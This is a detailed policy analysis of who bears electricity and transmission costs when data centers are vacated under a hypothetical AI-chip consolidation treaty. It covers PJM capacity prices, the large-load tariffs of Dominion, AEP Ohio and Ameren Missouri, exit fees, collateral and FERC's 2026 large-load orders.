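Utilities are also ordering other kinds of dedicated plant. *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google* (Patel, 2026) reports one such plan, announced in October 2026. Fuel cells generally come in factory-made modules, which should make them easier to move than a reactor. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) predicts that firm on-site supply relieves the grid by adding capacity, whereas buying clean-energy certificates does not. A dedicated plant left in place with a good grid connection would therefore be useful to the neighbors of a vacated site, even if they would not pay what it cost.

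### The 750 MW that AEP could not sell

An owner benefits from a high market price only if the rules allow it to sell. *Utilities adopt large load tariffs* (Jaffe, 2025) reported that AEP utilities in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky had acquired 750 MW of generating capacity for data centers that never materialized, and were trying to sell it to PJM.

The filings confirm the surplus, but its cause is less certain. These AEP utilities supply their own capacity instead of buying it in PJM's auctions, and PJM's rules let them sell at most 1,300 MW of any excess. In November 2025 they asked FERC to waive the limit so that they could sell up to 750 MW more for the year starting in June 2026. PJM (2025) supported the request, noting that the utilities had already sold 1,237.3 MW, but its filing doesn't mention data centers. PJM's independent market monitor and a trade group for power producers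 opposed the request. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, they said that AEP appeared to be offloading capacity it had bought for data centers that did not arrive.

FERC refused the waiver in February 2026. According to Utility Dive, FERC found that PJM had enough capacity for that year, partly because PJM had lowered its demand forecast, and that PJM was not looking to buy any in AEP's zone. FERC attributed the surplus to AEP's "own business decisions." It did not need to decide whether data centers were the reason, although the opponents' account is plausible.

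PJM's main auction for that year had cleared at $329.17 per megawatt-day. At that price, 750 MW would have earned about $90 million, which AEP could not collect through this sale. The market monitor objected that utilities whose customers guarantee their costs would undercut competitors who bear their own risks. The same objection could arise if a treaty left dozens of utilities with spare capacity at once. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in January 2026 that she wanted to limit waivers, so a government planning consolidation would do well to settle the resale rules beforehand.

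AEP may since have found a use for the surplus. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that the company's contracted large loads had risen 22% to 84 GW by October 2026. A utility that lost its data centers because of a treaty could not count on such growth.

### When many sites leave at once

So far we have treated the market price of power as fixed, which is reasonable for a single site. If many sites close, they may push the price down, and every surplus contract would then resell for less.

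Consolidation mostly moves electricity demand rather than reducing it, though. Chips moved from Ohio to Virginia use about as much power as before and stay in the same electricity market, PJM. The average price across a market should fall only if chips leave it or are switched off, or if the agreement stops companies from building new data centers there.

Wholesale electricity markets run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant still needed sets the price. When demand drops, that plant shuts down and a cheaper one sets the price. The economist Severin Borenstein writes in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that extra data-center demand has only a small effect on prices in the great majority of hours. Any fall in prices would therefore come mostly in the relatively few hours when supply is tight.

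Published estimates measure how much data-center growth raises power prices, so the effect of removing data centers has to be inferred by reversing them. *AI for AI* (2026) finds that growth at the pace projected for Texas would roughly double the average wholesale price within a decade if nobody built more supply. Removing all of that growth would then halve the price. The actual drop would be smaller, because companies do build more supply and a treaty would remove only some of the data centers. PJM's market monitor gave a much smaller figure, attributing 9% of the region's $56.7 billion in wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 to data centers (reported in Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

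Capacity prices are more sensitive to data-center demand. The monitor attributed 38% of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's latest auction to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). But the first data centers to leave might not lower the price at all, because the auction hit its $325 cap and still fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability. Two auctions earlier, the price hit the cap even though PJM had 139 MW more than it needed. If the next auction were similar, about 7,400 MW of demand, or more than seventy sites of 100 MW, would have to leave PJM before the capacity price fell.

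Canceled projects could have a larger effect than vacated sites. Utility Dive reports that data centers not yet built accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the auction for the year starting in June 2027. PJM buys capacity ahead of time based on a demand forecast, so the capacity price could fall as soon as PJM removed those projects from the forecast, even before any chips were moved. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates had already asked PJM, for other reasons, to delay the auction planned for December 2026 until it had cut data centers from the forecast. But prices from completed auctions run until May 2029, so some of the savings would take years to arrive.

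For the hypothetical site, assume departures and cancellations lower the market price by 20% for all ten remaining years. This is pessimistic for the operator, because power plant owners would probably close some plants in response and prices would partly recover.

| Market price before | Market price after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $36 | $77 million loss | $124 million loss |
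| $70 | $56 | $52 million gain | $21 million loss |

An operator could reasonably ask for compensation for the change between the last two columns, which is $46 million in the first row and $72 million in the second. The original $77 million loss arose because the operator had agreed to pay more than the power turned out to be worth, and it would have paid the same premium with its chips still in place. A negotiator could separate the two amounts by valuing each contract at the prices traders expected before the talks became public.

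Operators would also have a reason to sell early, because anyone who assigns a contract before the price drops leaves the buyer with the loss. A treaty with a 120-day deadline could therefore start a rush to sell as soon as it looked likely to pass.

When prices drop, others gain most of what the operator loses. A factory that needs 10 MW of capacity pays about $1.2 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day, and would pay $640,000 at $175, the lowest price PJM allowed in its latest auction. Households may also gain, depending on how their utility buys power. Borenstein describes such price changes as shifts of income between buyers and sellers. An operator's claim can include the fall in its contract's value, but a government calculating the national cost should subtract what other buyers save.

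Other customers could also get a more reliable supply. In a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, Synapse Energy Economics projected that PJM's shortages in 2030 would be nearly six times worse than its planning standard allows. In the study's scenario without new data centers, PJM meets the standard.

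## Collecting what the departing customer owes the utility

The operator of the 100 MW site owes money to the local utility in addition to its loss on the power purchase agreement. Under a financial agreement, the operator still buys its actual electricity from the utility. The utility built or reserved equipment to supply the site and expected decades of payments in return. The terms the operator signed when it connected mostly determine how much of that money the utility can collect after the chips are removed.

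Many utilities now set those terms in a large-load tariff, a set of regulator-approved prices and terms for very large electricity customers. Bertolacini and colleagues count 25 utilities in 19 states with tariffs specific to data centers. Regulators approved 18 of them in 2024 and 2025, and many more are under review.

The terms differ from one utility to another. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created a rate class called GS-5, effective January 1, 2027, for Dominion Energy customers that draw at least 25 MW and use power steadily. AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, has had a data-center tariff since July 2025, and the current version is in its tariff book (AEP Ohio, 2026). A plan for the utility Ameren Missouri took effect in December 2025. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order Denying Application for Rehearing* (2025) denied a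 consumer group's request for a rehearing.

### The protections, in the order they apply

The *contract term* sets how many years the customer must keep paying. Under GS-5 it is 14 years. Up to four of those can be a ramp period, when the customer contracts for less than its final capacity while it is still installing computers. AEP Ohio requires eight years after the ramp, and Ameren Missouri requires 12.

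During the contract term, the customer owes a *minimum demand charge*, a payment based on its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. A GS-5 customer with a 100 MW contract pays for at least 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation, even if it has removed every computer. The Virginia commission left the cost of PJM capacity out of the minimum, so an empty site would contribute little toward capacity that Dominion had already bought for it.

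AEP Ohio sets its minimum on a sliding scale, which comes to 82.5 MW for a customer of this size. It also bills for at least 85% of the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months, so a site that had peaked at 100 MW would pay for 85 MW during most of its first empty year. Ohio customers can choose who supplies their power, and the minimum mainly covers delivery. For a site connected at transmission voltage, AEP Ohio's fixed customer charges are only $26,800 a month. Nearly all the rest of the minimum comes from riders (add-on charges), including one for transmission costs shared across the region.

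The operator can reduce its contracted capacity only after a notice period. A GS-5 customer can give up 20% of its contracted capacity for free with 36 months' notice. MIRI's draft treaty would allow 120 days for moving the chips, so an operator that gave notice on the first day would still pay the full minimum for about 32 months after the site was empty. AEP Ohio offers no free reduction during the initial term. After that term, a customer can shrink or end its contract with three years' notice.

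*Capacity reassignment* passes part of the obligation to another customer. A GS-5 customer can transfer a further 30% this way, also with 36 months' notice. The Virginia commission noted that a customer may arrange to transfer its whole contract to someone who accepts the same terms.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the utility's summary for customers, describes much narrower conditions for transferring capacity. An operator can transfer at most 25% of its capacity, the transfer must be electrically feasible, and both customers must attest that no money changed hands for the capacity itself. The new customer must also take service under the data-center tariff, so a factory could not take over the capacity under this clause. An operator moving its chips to a receiving site in AEP Ohio's territory might benefit, but few others might want the capacity after an agreement that emptied many data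 centers.

An *exit fee* is what a customer owes for ending its electricity contract early. Under GS-5, it equals all the minimum charges left in the contract, minus any that another customer takes over. AEP Ohio's fee is 36 months of minimum charges. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* describes it as a penalty of three years' payments, which makes leaving sound cheaper than it is. A customer can choose the fee only after the fifth year following the ramp, when the eight-year period has exactly three years left. The fee is therefore never less than the remaining minimum charges, and a customer that leaves earlier owes all of them.

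If the operator doesn't pay, the utility can draw on the operator's *collateral*, which may be cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from another company. Dominion will require $1.5 million per MW, cut by up to 70% for customers with good credit, and will release one fourteenth of it each year. AEP Ohio asks for half of the contract's total minimum charges, but asks for nothing from a customer whose credit rating is at least A- (A3 on Moody's scale) and whose cash exceeds ten times the collateral requirement.

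| | Dominion GS-5 | AEP Ohio | Ameren Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest customer | 25 MW | Just over 25 MW | 75 MW |
| Contract term | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 | 8 years, plus a ramp of up to 4 | 12 years, plus a ramp of up to 5 |
| Minimum demand for a 100 MW site | 85 MW for wires, 60 MW for generation | 82.5 MW, mainly for wires | 80 MW |
| Notice to end or reduce service | 36 months | 3 years, once the initial term is over | 36 months |
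| Cost of leaving early | All remaining minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges | Apparently up to 5 years of minimum bills |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% | Half of all minimum charges, or none with strong credit | 2 years of minimum bills |

The Missouri terms come from a Missouri Public Service Commission press release and from the utility. Ameren Missouri (2026) gives the 80% minimum. According to an Ameren Missouri slide presentation, the termination fee appears to be capped at the minimum bills for five years or for the rest of the contract, whichever is shorter. The regulator also mentions a separate exit fee and an additional charge for giving less than 36 months' notice, so the total could be higher.

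Bertolacini and colleagues report that long contracts, minimum demand charges, exit fees and collateral all recur in the new tariffs, but they don't count how many utilities use each one. They say collateral commonly ranges from 12 to 25 times the customer's largest monthly bill or minimum charge. Ameren Missouri requires two years' worth, which is near the top of that range.

The protections are much less common when older tariffs are included. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another E3 study, compared five tariffs from Virginia, Georgia, Illinois and Texas. Only GS-5 had a minimum demand requirement. Two set no minimum contract length, and Georgia Power's minimum was five years. The sample is small, and the Illinois tariff stands in for a data-center tariff that does not yet exist, but a negotiator should not assume that a given site is covered.

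### If the customer never arrives

Bertolacini and colleagues modeled how GS-5 would apply to a 100 MW data center that never opens after Dominion has built everything needed to serve it. The power plants and transmission cost $415 million in present value. In the model, the customer pays nothing under the earlier tariff, so the system bears the full cost. Under GS-5, the customer pays a $215 million exit fee and Dominion keeps $142 million in collateral, which leaves a net cost of $57 million after rounding. The study estimates that this remaining cost would raise average rates by $0.000042 per kilowatt-hour, or about 50 cents a year for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

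CloudHQ, a data-center developer, paid for the study, reviewed it before publication, and took part in the Virginia case that produced GS-5. E3 says the conclusions are its own.

Some of the assumptions probably overstate the loss. In the model, Dominion has no spare capacity, so it needs new plant to serve the data center, and nobody else uses or buys that plant after the project fails. The supply is 60% purchases from PJM's market and 10% each from solar, wind, gas and four-hour batteries, with five miles of new gas pipeline. The study covers 25 years and uses the riders from GS-4, Dominion's older tariff for large customers, because Dominion had not yet set the riders for GS-5.

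The study's base case includes about $114 million for transmission, but it assumes only one mile of new line at $10,000 per MW-mile, which would cost $1 million for this site. Most of the $114 million must therefore be for something else, which a regulator would need to identify before applying the model elsewhere.

How the model treats collateral affects the result more. Bertolacini and colleagues add collateral to the exit fee, but collateral normally secures a debt, so a utility that draws on it has collected part of what the customer owes. The Virginia order requires Dominion to return cash collateral with interest and does not provide for Dominion to keep it after the customer has paid the fee. The model also assumes that the customer posts full collateral, which only a customer with weak credit would do, and still pays the whole exit fee.

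The table recalculates the result from the study's own figures.

| What Dominion collects | Recovered ($ million) | Net cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit fee plus full collateral, as published | 357 | 57 |
| Exit fee, with the collateral counted toward it | 215 | 200 |
| Full collateral and nothing else | 142 | 273 |
| Collateral cut by 70% for good credit, and nothing else | 43 | 372 |

For a customer that pays what it owes, $200 million seems a better estimate than $57 million. GS-5 would still cut the loss by about half.

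### If the customer leaves in year five

A customer that leaves in year five has paid five years of bills, but the utility has less left to claim. Under GS-5, nine years of minimum charges remain instead of 14, and Dominion has released more than a third of the collateral. The plant is also certain to have been built by then, whereas if a project fails early enough, the utility can cancel whatever it has not yet built.

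Under AEP Ohio's terms, a customer that cancels before its connection date, or delays by more than a year, must reimburse the full construction cost. A customer that signs a contract and never switches on generally pays for 100% of its contracted capacity. Neither rule helps the utility in year five, because the duty to reimburse construction costs expires once the work is complete, and a customer that has been in service pays only the usual minimum.

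For GS-5, the exit fee follows from the remaining minimum charges:

Exit fee = yearly minimum charges × years left in the contract

Feng and colleagues put GS-5's demand charges at an average of $244 per kilowatt a year, or $24.4 million a year for 100 MW. They do not split the charges between wires and generation, so the example assumes half for each.

($12.2 million × 85%) + ($12.2 million × 60%) = $17.7 million a year

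$17.7 million × 9 years = $159 million

The fee depends only moderately on the assumed split between generation and wires. It would be $132 million if the whole charge were for generation and $187 million if it were all for wires. As a rough check, nine fourteenths of the $215 million in E3's model is $138 million.

The Virginia order does not mention a discount for paying the remaining charges all at once. If the operator paid them year by year, their present value would be $120 million at the 6% rate used for the building, assuming that utility rates keep pace with inflation. Paying the exit fee immediately would cost the operator $39 million more.

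The operator could save more by using the notice period. If it gave notice on the day the chips left, a 20% reduction would take effect after three years and save $21 million over the remaining six, before discounting. If another customer took over a further 30 MW at the same time, the saving would grow by $32 million. The exit fee takes account of reassigned capacity, but the order does not make clear whether an operator that has already closed its site can still claim the free 20% reduction. An operator might therefore keep some ordinary servers running so that it still counts as operating, which would also keep the grid connection available for a new tenant.

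These charges come on top of the loss on a financial power purchase agreement. If the utility signed the agreement and passes on its cost, some of the generation charge may pay for the same power plant, and an analyst should count that part only once.

### Where the protections fall short

GS-5's contract and collateral terms apply only to customers that sign and first take service on or after January 1, 2027, so no site could have five years of service under a GS-5 contract before 2032. An agreement that took effect sooner would mostly affect sites with older contracts. According to Feng and colleagues, GS-4 has a one-year minimum contract and no minimum billing, so the $159 million exit fee could shrink to little or nothing.

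GS-5's minimum demand charges exempt customers that were taking service before 2016, but they do appear to cover most large existing customers that connected later. Without a long contract, though, an existing customer could probably avoid the charges by ending its service. The Virginia commission also gave existing customers one chance to lower their contracted demand without penalty before the new terms begin.

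Ohio has the same problem on a larger scale. New Project Media reports that AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW of data centers before its tariff took effect, and 5,642 MW under the tariff. Customers with more than two thirds of the contracted capacity therefore keep their original contract lengths and collateral, and their minimum demand is 60% of contracted capacity or of their recent peak.

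Even with a long contract, the utility can also collect little from a customer that has no money. A developer may set up a separate company for each data center, and once the chips are gone, that company may own only an empty building on which its lenders have first claim. AEP Ohio will accept a guarantee from the parent or another affiliate, but only if the guarantor meets the credit and cash tests that would have excused the customer from posting collateral. It can also reassess the collateral requirement when a customer's finances or ownership change.

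Consolidation could weaken many guarantees at once. A parent company that earns most of its money from AI might lose income, and perhaps its credit rating, just when several utilities asked it to pay. A letter of credit from an unrelated bank would be more reliable. Under its rules, AEP Ohio can draw the full amount if the customer fails to renew the letter at least 30 days before it expires, which gives the utility some protection even if the customer stops cooperating.

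Collateral also shrinks as the contract runs. The table shows how much would remain after five years, assuming a four-year ramp in Ohio and a constant two years of collateral in Missouri. For AEP Ohio, it assumes that each annual reduction equals what the customer paid that year.

| | Owed after five years | Collateral held | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion GS-5, weak credit | $159 million | $96 million | 61% |
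| Dominion GS-5, largest credit reduction | $159 million | $29 million | 18% |
| AEP Ohio, collateral required | 7 years of minimum charges | About 1.5 years | 22% |
| Ameren Missouri | 5 years of minimum bills | 2 years | 40% |

AEP Ohio's collateral initially covers half of what the customer will owe, compared with about 60% for a Dominion customer with weak credit, and AEP Ohio returns it much faster. A regulator preparing for consolidation could slow the release of collateral, but this would tie up developers' money for longer and might drive away customers that would have paid reliably. Bertolacini and colleagues raise the same concern about excessive collateral in general.

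Even a customer that pays in full may leave the utility with unrecovered costs, because the plant lasts longer than the contract. The $40 million substation from the earlier example would still have $26 million on the utility's books after 14 years. Minimum charges also recover much less than a working site's bills. In E3's base case, they make up $219 million of the $836 million that the data center pays. In the study, an operating data center would pay back the plant's $415 million cost in about 13 years, but 14 years of minimum charges alone are worth $215 million, roughly half that cost.

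An exit fee may not lower other customers' bills immediately either. The Virginia commission has not decided how to treat the money when it sets rates. It told Dominion to report any payments in later rate reviews and propose what to do with them.

### When a government orders the chips out

Regulators designed these fees mainly for customers that misjudge their needs, run out of money or find a cheaper location. An operator that lost its chips under a treaty could argue that it did not choose to leave.

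This argument looks weak under the Virginia order. A GS-5 customer owes the exit fee if it "ceases operations or otherwise defaults" during the contract, whatever the reason. The commission approved exemptions from the minimum charges for necessary and planned maintenance and for some older customers, but none for government orders. Individual service agreements could still contain such an exemption, so a negotiator should ask for the agreements as well as the tariff.

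The operator has a stronger argument under the Ohio wording. AEP Ohio's customers owe the minimum charges even when they are "choosing" to cut back or end their service, and the exit fee is available when a customer "chooses" to pay it. An operator could argue that these words cover only voluntary decisions. AEP Ohio could reply that the words were meant to rule out an excuse, not to limit who has to pay, and that an operator without chips can still take electricity. AEP Ohio seems to have the better argument, because the minimum charge depends on contracted capacity and the clause makes no exception for changes in law. General contract law would probably not help the operator either, for the same reason as with a power purchase agreement.

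In Missouri, the additional fee applies when a customer "seeks to terminate" with less than 36 months' notice. An operator given 120 days to empty its site could reasonably object to paying extra for a deadline it did not set. It would have a harder time avoiding the basic fee, because Ameren Missouri describes its termination fees as applying whenever a customer fails to meet its minimum obligations.

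If the two sides go to court, the form of collateral may determine who holds the money during the case. A utility with cash or a letter of credit could probably collect before the dispute is resolved, while one with a parent company's guarantee might have to sue for payment. Governments could avoid most of these disputes by stating in the law that implements the agreement whether exit fees remain due and whether the short-notice charges apply. The law would have to cover the older contracts too, and governments would need to pass it before operators start giving notice.

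## Dividing the cost of transmission upgrades

An exit fee goes to the utility that served the data center. But some of the equipment the site needed belongs to the wider transmission grid, and customers of other utilities, sometimes in other states, help pay for it. When the 100 MW site closes, those customers take over part of its share of the cost, and they may never receive any of the exit fee.

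### Site equipment and network upgrades

*Site equipment* is the substation and the short line that connect one customer to the grid. Nobody else uses it, so utilities often make the customer pay in advance. The earlier examples assume that the utility paid for the 100 MW site's substation. If the operator had paid instead, it would bear any loss on the $35 million left on the books after five years, and the utility would have nothing to recover.

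A *network upgrade* reinforces the shared transmission grid. It might be a larger transformer 30 miles from the data center, or heavier wires on an existing line. Power flows through it to many customers, so grid operators usually spread the cost among them.

In PJM, who pays for the transmission upgrades a data center needs depends on how it gets its transmission service, as FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains. A customer that applies to PJM for new service pays for all the upgrades that PJM would not have needed without it. But a utility that already has transmission service can add a data center to its existing load. The owner of the local lines then plans the upgrades, and everyone in the zone, which is roughly the territory of one transmission owner, shares the cost. PJM checks only that these local projects do not harm the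 rest of the grid. A data center that buys from its local utility normally connects this way, so it may pay nothing in advance for network upgrades.

When many data centers together create the need for a large regional line, PJM divides half the cost among its zones by their shares of peak demand. It divides the other half using a model that estimates how much of the line's power serves each zone. For smaller lines in the regional plan, PJM uses only the model.

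| | Who pays while the site runs | Who pays once the chips are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Site equipment | The operator in advance, or the utility, which recovers the cost through its rates | The operator if it paid in advance; otherwise the utility's other customers or shareholders, less any exit fee |
| Local network upgrade | Everyone in the zone, by peak demand | Everyone left in the zone |
| Regional line | All zones, by peak demand and modeled use | All zones, with more of the cost on the others |

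PJM's board approved a net $12.24 billion of regional reliability projects in February 2026, though not all of them are for data centers (PJM, 2026).

### How the charge rises when load leaves

Within a zone, the calculation is a simple division:

Charge per MW = the zone's yearly transmission cost ÷ the zone's peak demand

Suppose a zone has a peak demand of 20,000 MW and a transmission cost of $2 billion a year (both assumed), or $100,000 per megawatt. If 2,000 MW of data centers leave and the cost stays the same, the remaining customers pay $111,111 per megawatt, about 11% more. Together they pay an extra $200 million a year. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay $333 a year for transmission instead of $300.

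The 100 MW site has a much smaller effect by itself. It paid $10 million a year, and losing that money raises everyone else's charge by 0.5%, or $1.50 a year for the same household.

Customers in small zones are more exposed to the loss of new load. According to FERC's order, the utility AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its current peak. If AES Ohio built a grid for that load and then lost all of the new load, the charge per megawatt for its other customers would also nearly triple.

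The effect is smaller for regional lines because more customers share the cost. If all of PJM has a peak of 160,000 MW (assumed) and loses 2,000 MW, the charge per MW for the half of the cost divided by peak demand rises by only 1.3%. The share paid by the zone that lost the data centers falls, and customers in other zones make up the difference. Transmission charges in one state could therefore rise because of a vacated site several hundred miles away.

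These changes arrive late because PJM updates the shares each January, using peak demand in the 12 months that ended the previous October. Suppose a zone's demand peaks in July and its data centers close in September 2027. PJM would still count them in the zone's share until January 2029. Until then, the utility that served the data centers keeps paying their part of the transmission bill, so it needs the minimum charges from their contracts to start immediately.

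Much of the shift is a transfer between groups of customers. If the 2,000 MW moved to a second zone of the same size and cost, with enough spare grid capacity, the second zone's charge would fall to $90,909 per MW. Its existing customers would save $182 million a year and the data centers would save $18 million, which together equal the $200 million that customers in the first zone would lose. The country as a whole loses only if it has to build new lines for the receiving sites while lines near the vacated ones sit idle.

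### How long the increase lasts

Until new load replaces the load that left, the remaining customers would pay 11% more than if the data centers had stayed. Depreciation lowers the zone's total cost over the years but does not remove this increase, because the cost would also have fallen with the data centers still there.

The next table assumes that 500 MW of new load arrives each year and needs no further upgrades.

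| Years after the data centers leave | Peak demand (MW) | Charge per MW | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | $111,111 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 18,500 | $108,108 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 19,000 | $105,263 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 19,500 | $102,564 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 20,000 | $100,000 | None |

The original customers would pay about $490 million extra over the four years. This figure counts all new load as a replacement for the data centers, which overstates the offset. A factory that would have come to the zone anyway would have lowered everyone's charge even if the data centers had stayed. Only load that comes because their departure freed up capacity should count as an offset.

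A strict treaty would also remove the most likely source of new load. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers will account for 30 GW of it, according to FERC. That leaves 2 GW of other growth across the region in six years, the same amount that one zone loses in the example. Even without a treaty, PJM's utilities have cut their large-load forecasts. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of backstop power supply for data centers, but it may now need as little as 630 MW because of those cuts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

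### The hypothetical site's share

A worked example in the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* gives a rough guide to the cost of grid upgrades for the 100 MW site. The office is a state agency that represents residential customers. In its example, a 200 MW data center requires $232 million of transmission investment, which costs $36 million in the first year. Under PJM's rules, other customers pay $15 million of that, or 42%, while the data center is running normally. If it closed, they would have to pay the other $21 million too.

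The office is campaigning to change these rules, so it has a reason to choose a striking example. But its example works out to $116 million for 100 MW (half of $232 million), very close to the $114 million that Bertolacini and colleagues include for transmission in their model of a 100 MW site in Virginia. If we assume a 40-year life, about $100 million of the $116 million would remain undepreciated after five years. If we also assume that other customers would eventually need half of the capacity, the stranded cost would be about $50 million.

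The $10 million a year that moves to other customers has a present value of $74 million over ten years, at the 6% rate used for the building. Much of that money pays for older lines that people still use, and the rest overlaps with the $50 million.

An exit fee would offset part of the $74 million. If the site's contract covered 85% of its transmission charge for nine more years, as under Dominion's new tariff, about $16 million would remain after the fee. This estimate assumes the fee reaches the customers who pay the higher transmission charge, which current rules do not guarantee.

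### FERC's June 2026 orders

A data center pays its exit fee under a state-approved retail tariff, while FERC regulates the wholesale transmission rate. Several parties told FERC that a retail tariff protects the local utility and its own customers but nobody else in the zone. In the zone that lost 2,000 MW, for example, a town-owned utility with a peak of 100 MW would pay $1.1 million more a year for transmission. Even if the departing data centers paid their exit fees in full to the large utility next door, the town's bill would not fall unless that utility used the money to reduce the wholesale rate. The Kansas regulator raised a similar concern about the cost of regional lines, which its own minimum charges for large customers cannot cover.

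On June 18, 2026, FERC addressed this gap by ordering six regional grid operators, including PJM, to each justify their existing rules or propose new ones. FERC's findings are preliminary, so they do not yet require a particular solution.

Under one part of the PJM order, PJM would publish in one searchable place the local network upgrades that large loads need and the estimated cost of each. State regulators could then see which costs came from data centers and assign those costs to the data centers in retail rates.

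The other main part is a standard *cost recovery agreement* between PJM, the transmission owner and the customer that takes transmission service for the data center, usually the local utility. This customer would promise a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's costs, based on the megawatts it requested, and would post collateral. The transmission owner would have to credit the payments against its revenue requirement, so every customer in the zone would benefit, including the town in the example. *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large load should contribute to the cost of running the shared grid as well as paying for upgrades assigned directly to it. FERC has not set the amount, but it asked for proposals on both the minimum contribution and the collateral, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to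 Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

FERC's wording does not clearly cover a data center that closes early through consolidation, which is a significant gap. The minimum contribution it describes is due if the customer takes less service than expected because the data center "does not materialize as planned or is not developed at all." The 100 MW site was built and ran for five of its planned 15 years. One could argue that it did not materialize as planned, but a negotiator should not rely on that. It would be safer to ask for an agreement that lasts as long as the upgrade's expected payback period and mentions early closure.

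The rules would also apply mainly to future sites. FERC suggests defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts, and says it does not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. Some existing sites have voluntary agreements of this kind. FERC requires companies to file any that guarantee money toward a wholesale transmission rate, so a regulator can check whether a particular site has one.

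### What the grid operators proposed

The replies were first due in August, but FERC extended the deadline to mid-November, according to Utility Dive (2026). PJM filed on November 16. Under its plan, called Fast Energization, PJM would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the expected study time from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) adds that developers would have to make financial commitments earlier, and that states would get a clear view of the costs so they could bill large loads. The announcement gives no terms for a cost recovery agreement.

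Other operators focused on data centers that can reduce their demand, rules for customers that bring their own power supply, and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Five operators have submitted reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

None of this is settled. PJM asked for 60 days of comments, which would end in mid-January 2027, and a decision within 120 days, by mid-March. The original schedule allowed 30 days for comments, until about December 15, according to RMI's *Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders*. Large electricity buyers are already objecting. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) writes for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association that the plan would slow down new power plants and new customers. Even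 if PJM is right that the study would take one year, a receiving site that needed more power could not complete the study within the 120 days that MIRI's draft treaty allows for moving chips.

Changing how PJM divides transmission costs also has to involve the companies that own the lines, because they hold the right to file changes to those provisions. PARSEC (2026), a committee of states in the PJM region, pointed this out in a separate case.

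### Should the data center pay for everything?

Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that consumer advocates from five states complained in July 2026 that the PJM order did not change how the costs of network upgrades are allocated, which they consider the main issue. FERC agrees, says the order is not meant to alter the existing regional methods, and relies on the states to protect households through retail rates. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel replies that Maryland can divide only the costs assigned to Maryland and has no power to shift any of them to a data center in Virginia.

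Some politicians want data centers to pay the full cost of grid upgrades. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, offers faster permits to data centers that accept a set of standards, including paying all network upgrade costs that the project causes "in whole or in part."

Severin Borenstein argues on the Energy Institute Blog that dividing the cost of upgrades is simple only when a data center is so isolated on the grid that nobody else will ever use the equipment. A new substation may help customers who are already nearby or who arrive later. Using up a line's spare capacity has a cost even when nobody builds anything, because other customers may need that capacity in a few years. He notes that grid operators generally spread these costs for such reasons, even when some companies benefit more than others.

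The advocates have the better argument about who can fix the problem, because publishing a cost does not change which state's customers pay it. But Borenstein's point matters more once a site is empty. If the remaining customers use 40% of an upgrade that still has $100 million to be paid off, charging the departed data center the full amount would give those customers $40 million of grid capacity for free, while charging it nothing would make them pay $60 million for capacity they don't need. A fairer agreement would require collateral for the full amount and release part of it whenever another customer took up some of the capacity.

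Data-center companies worry about paying twice for the same transmission facilities. In Wisconsin, the transmission owner ATC and its affiliate, the utility WEPCo, negotiated a minimum transmission charge for Microsoft's planned campus. Microsoft told FERC that the two companies had left it out of the talks, that it could pay twice, and that the early termination fee would give ATC a windfall. ATC and WEPCo say the agreements protect other customers. The Wisconsin regulator told FERC that the terms improve on past practice but need more work. Utility Dive reported in August that Microsoft had asked for a settlement judge.

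The complaint about double payment seems reasonable if the customer owes both the ordinary transmission charge and a separate payment for the same upgrade. Crediting one against the other would fix the double payment. When a customer vacates a site, a regulator should also check that the termination fee stops growing once the transmission owner has recovered its cost.

### Lines still under construction

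A treaty could take effect while transmission owners are building lines for data centers that will never use them. Jefferies analysts told clients in August 2026 that Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL were increasing their transmission investment partly because of data centers.

First, the planners have to decide whether to finish each line. Suppose a line has a budget of $200 million, of which $80 million has been spent and can't be recovered, and canceling it would cost $10 million in contractor fees. Stopping would save $110 million. If the line is worth more than that to the remaining customers, perhaps because it relieves congestion, the owner should finish it.

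If the owner stops, it has spent $90 million, including the fees. Reusing $15 million of transformers and steel elsewhere (all these figures are assumed) leaves $75 million. FERC's rules then determine who pays:

| | Customers pay | Shareholders pay |
|---|---|---|
| FERC approved full recovery before the spending began | $75 million | Nothing |
| No such approval | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |

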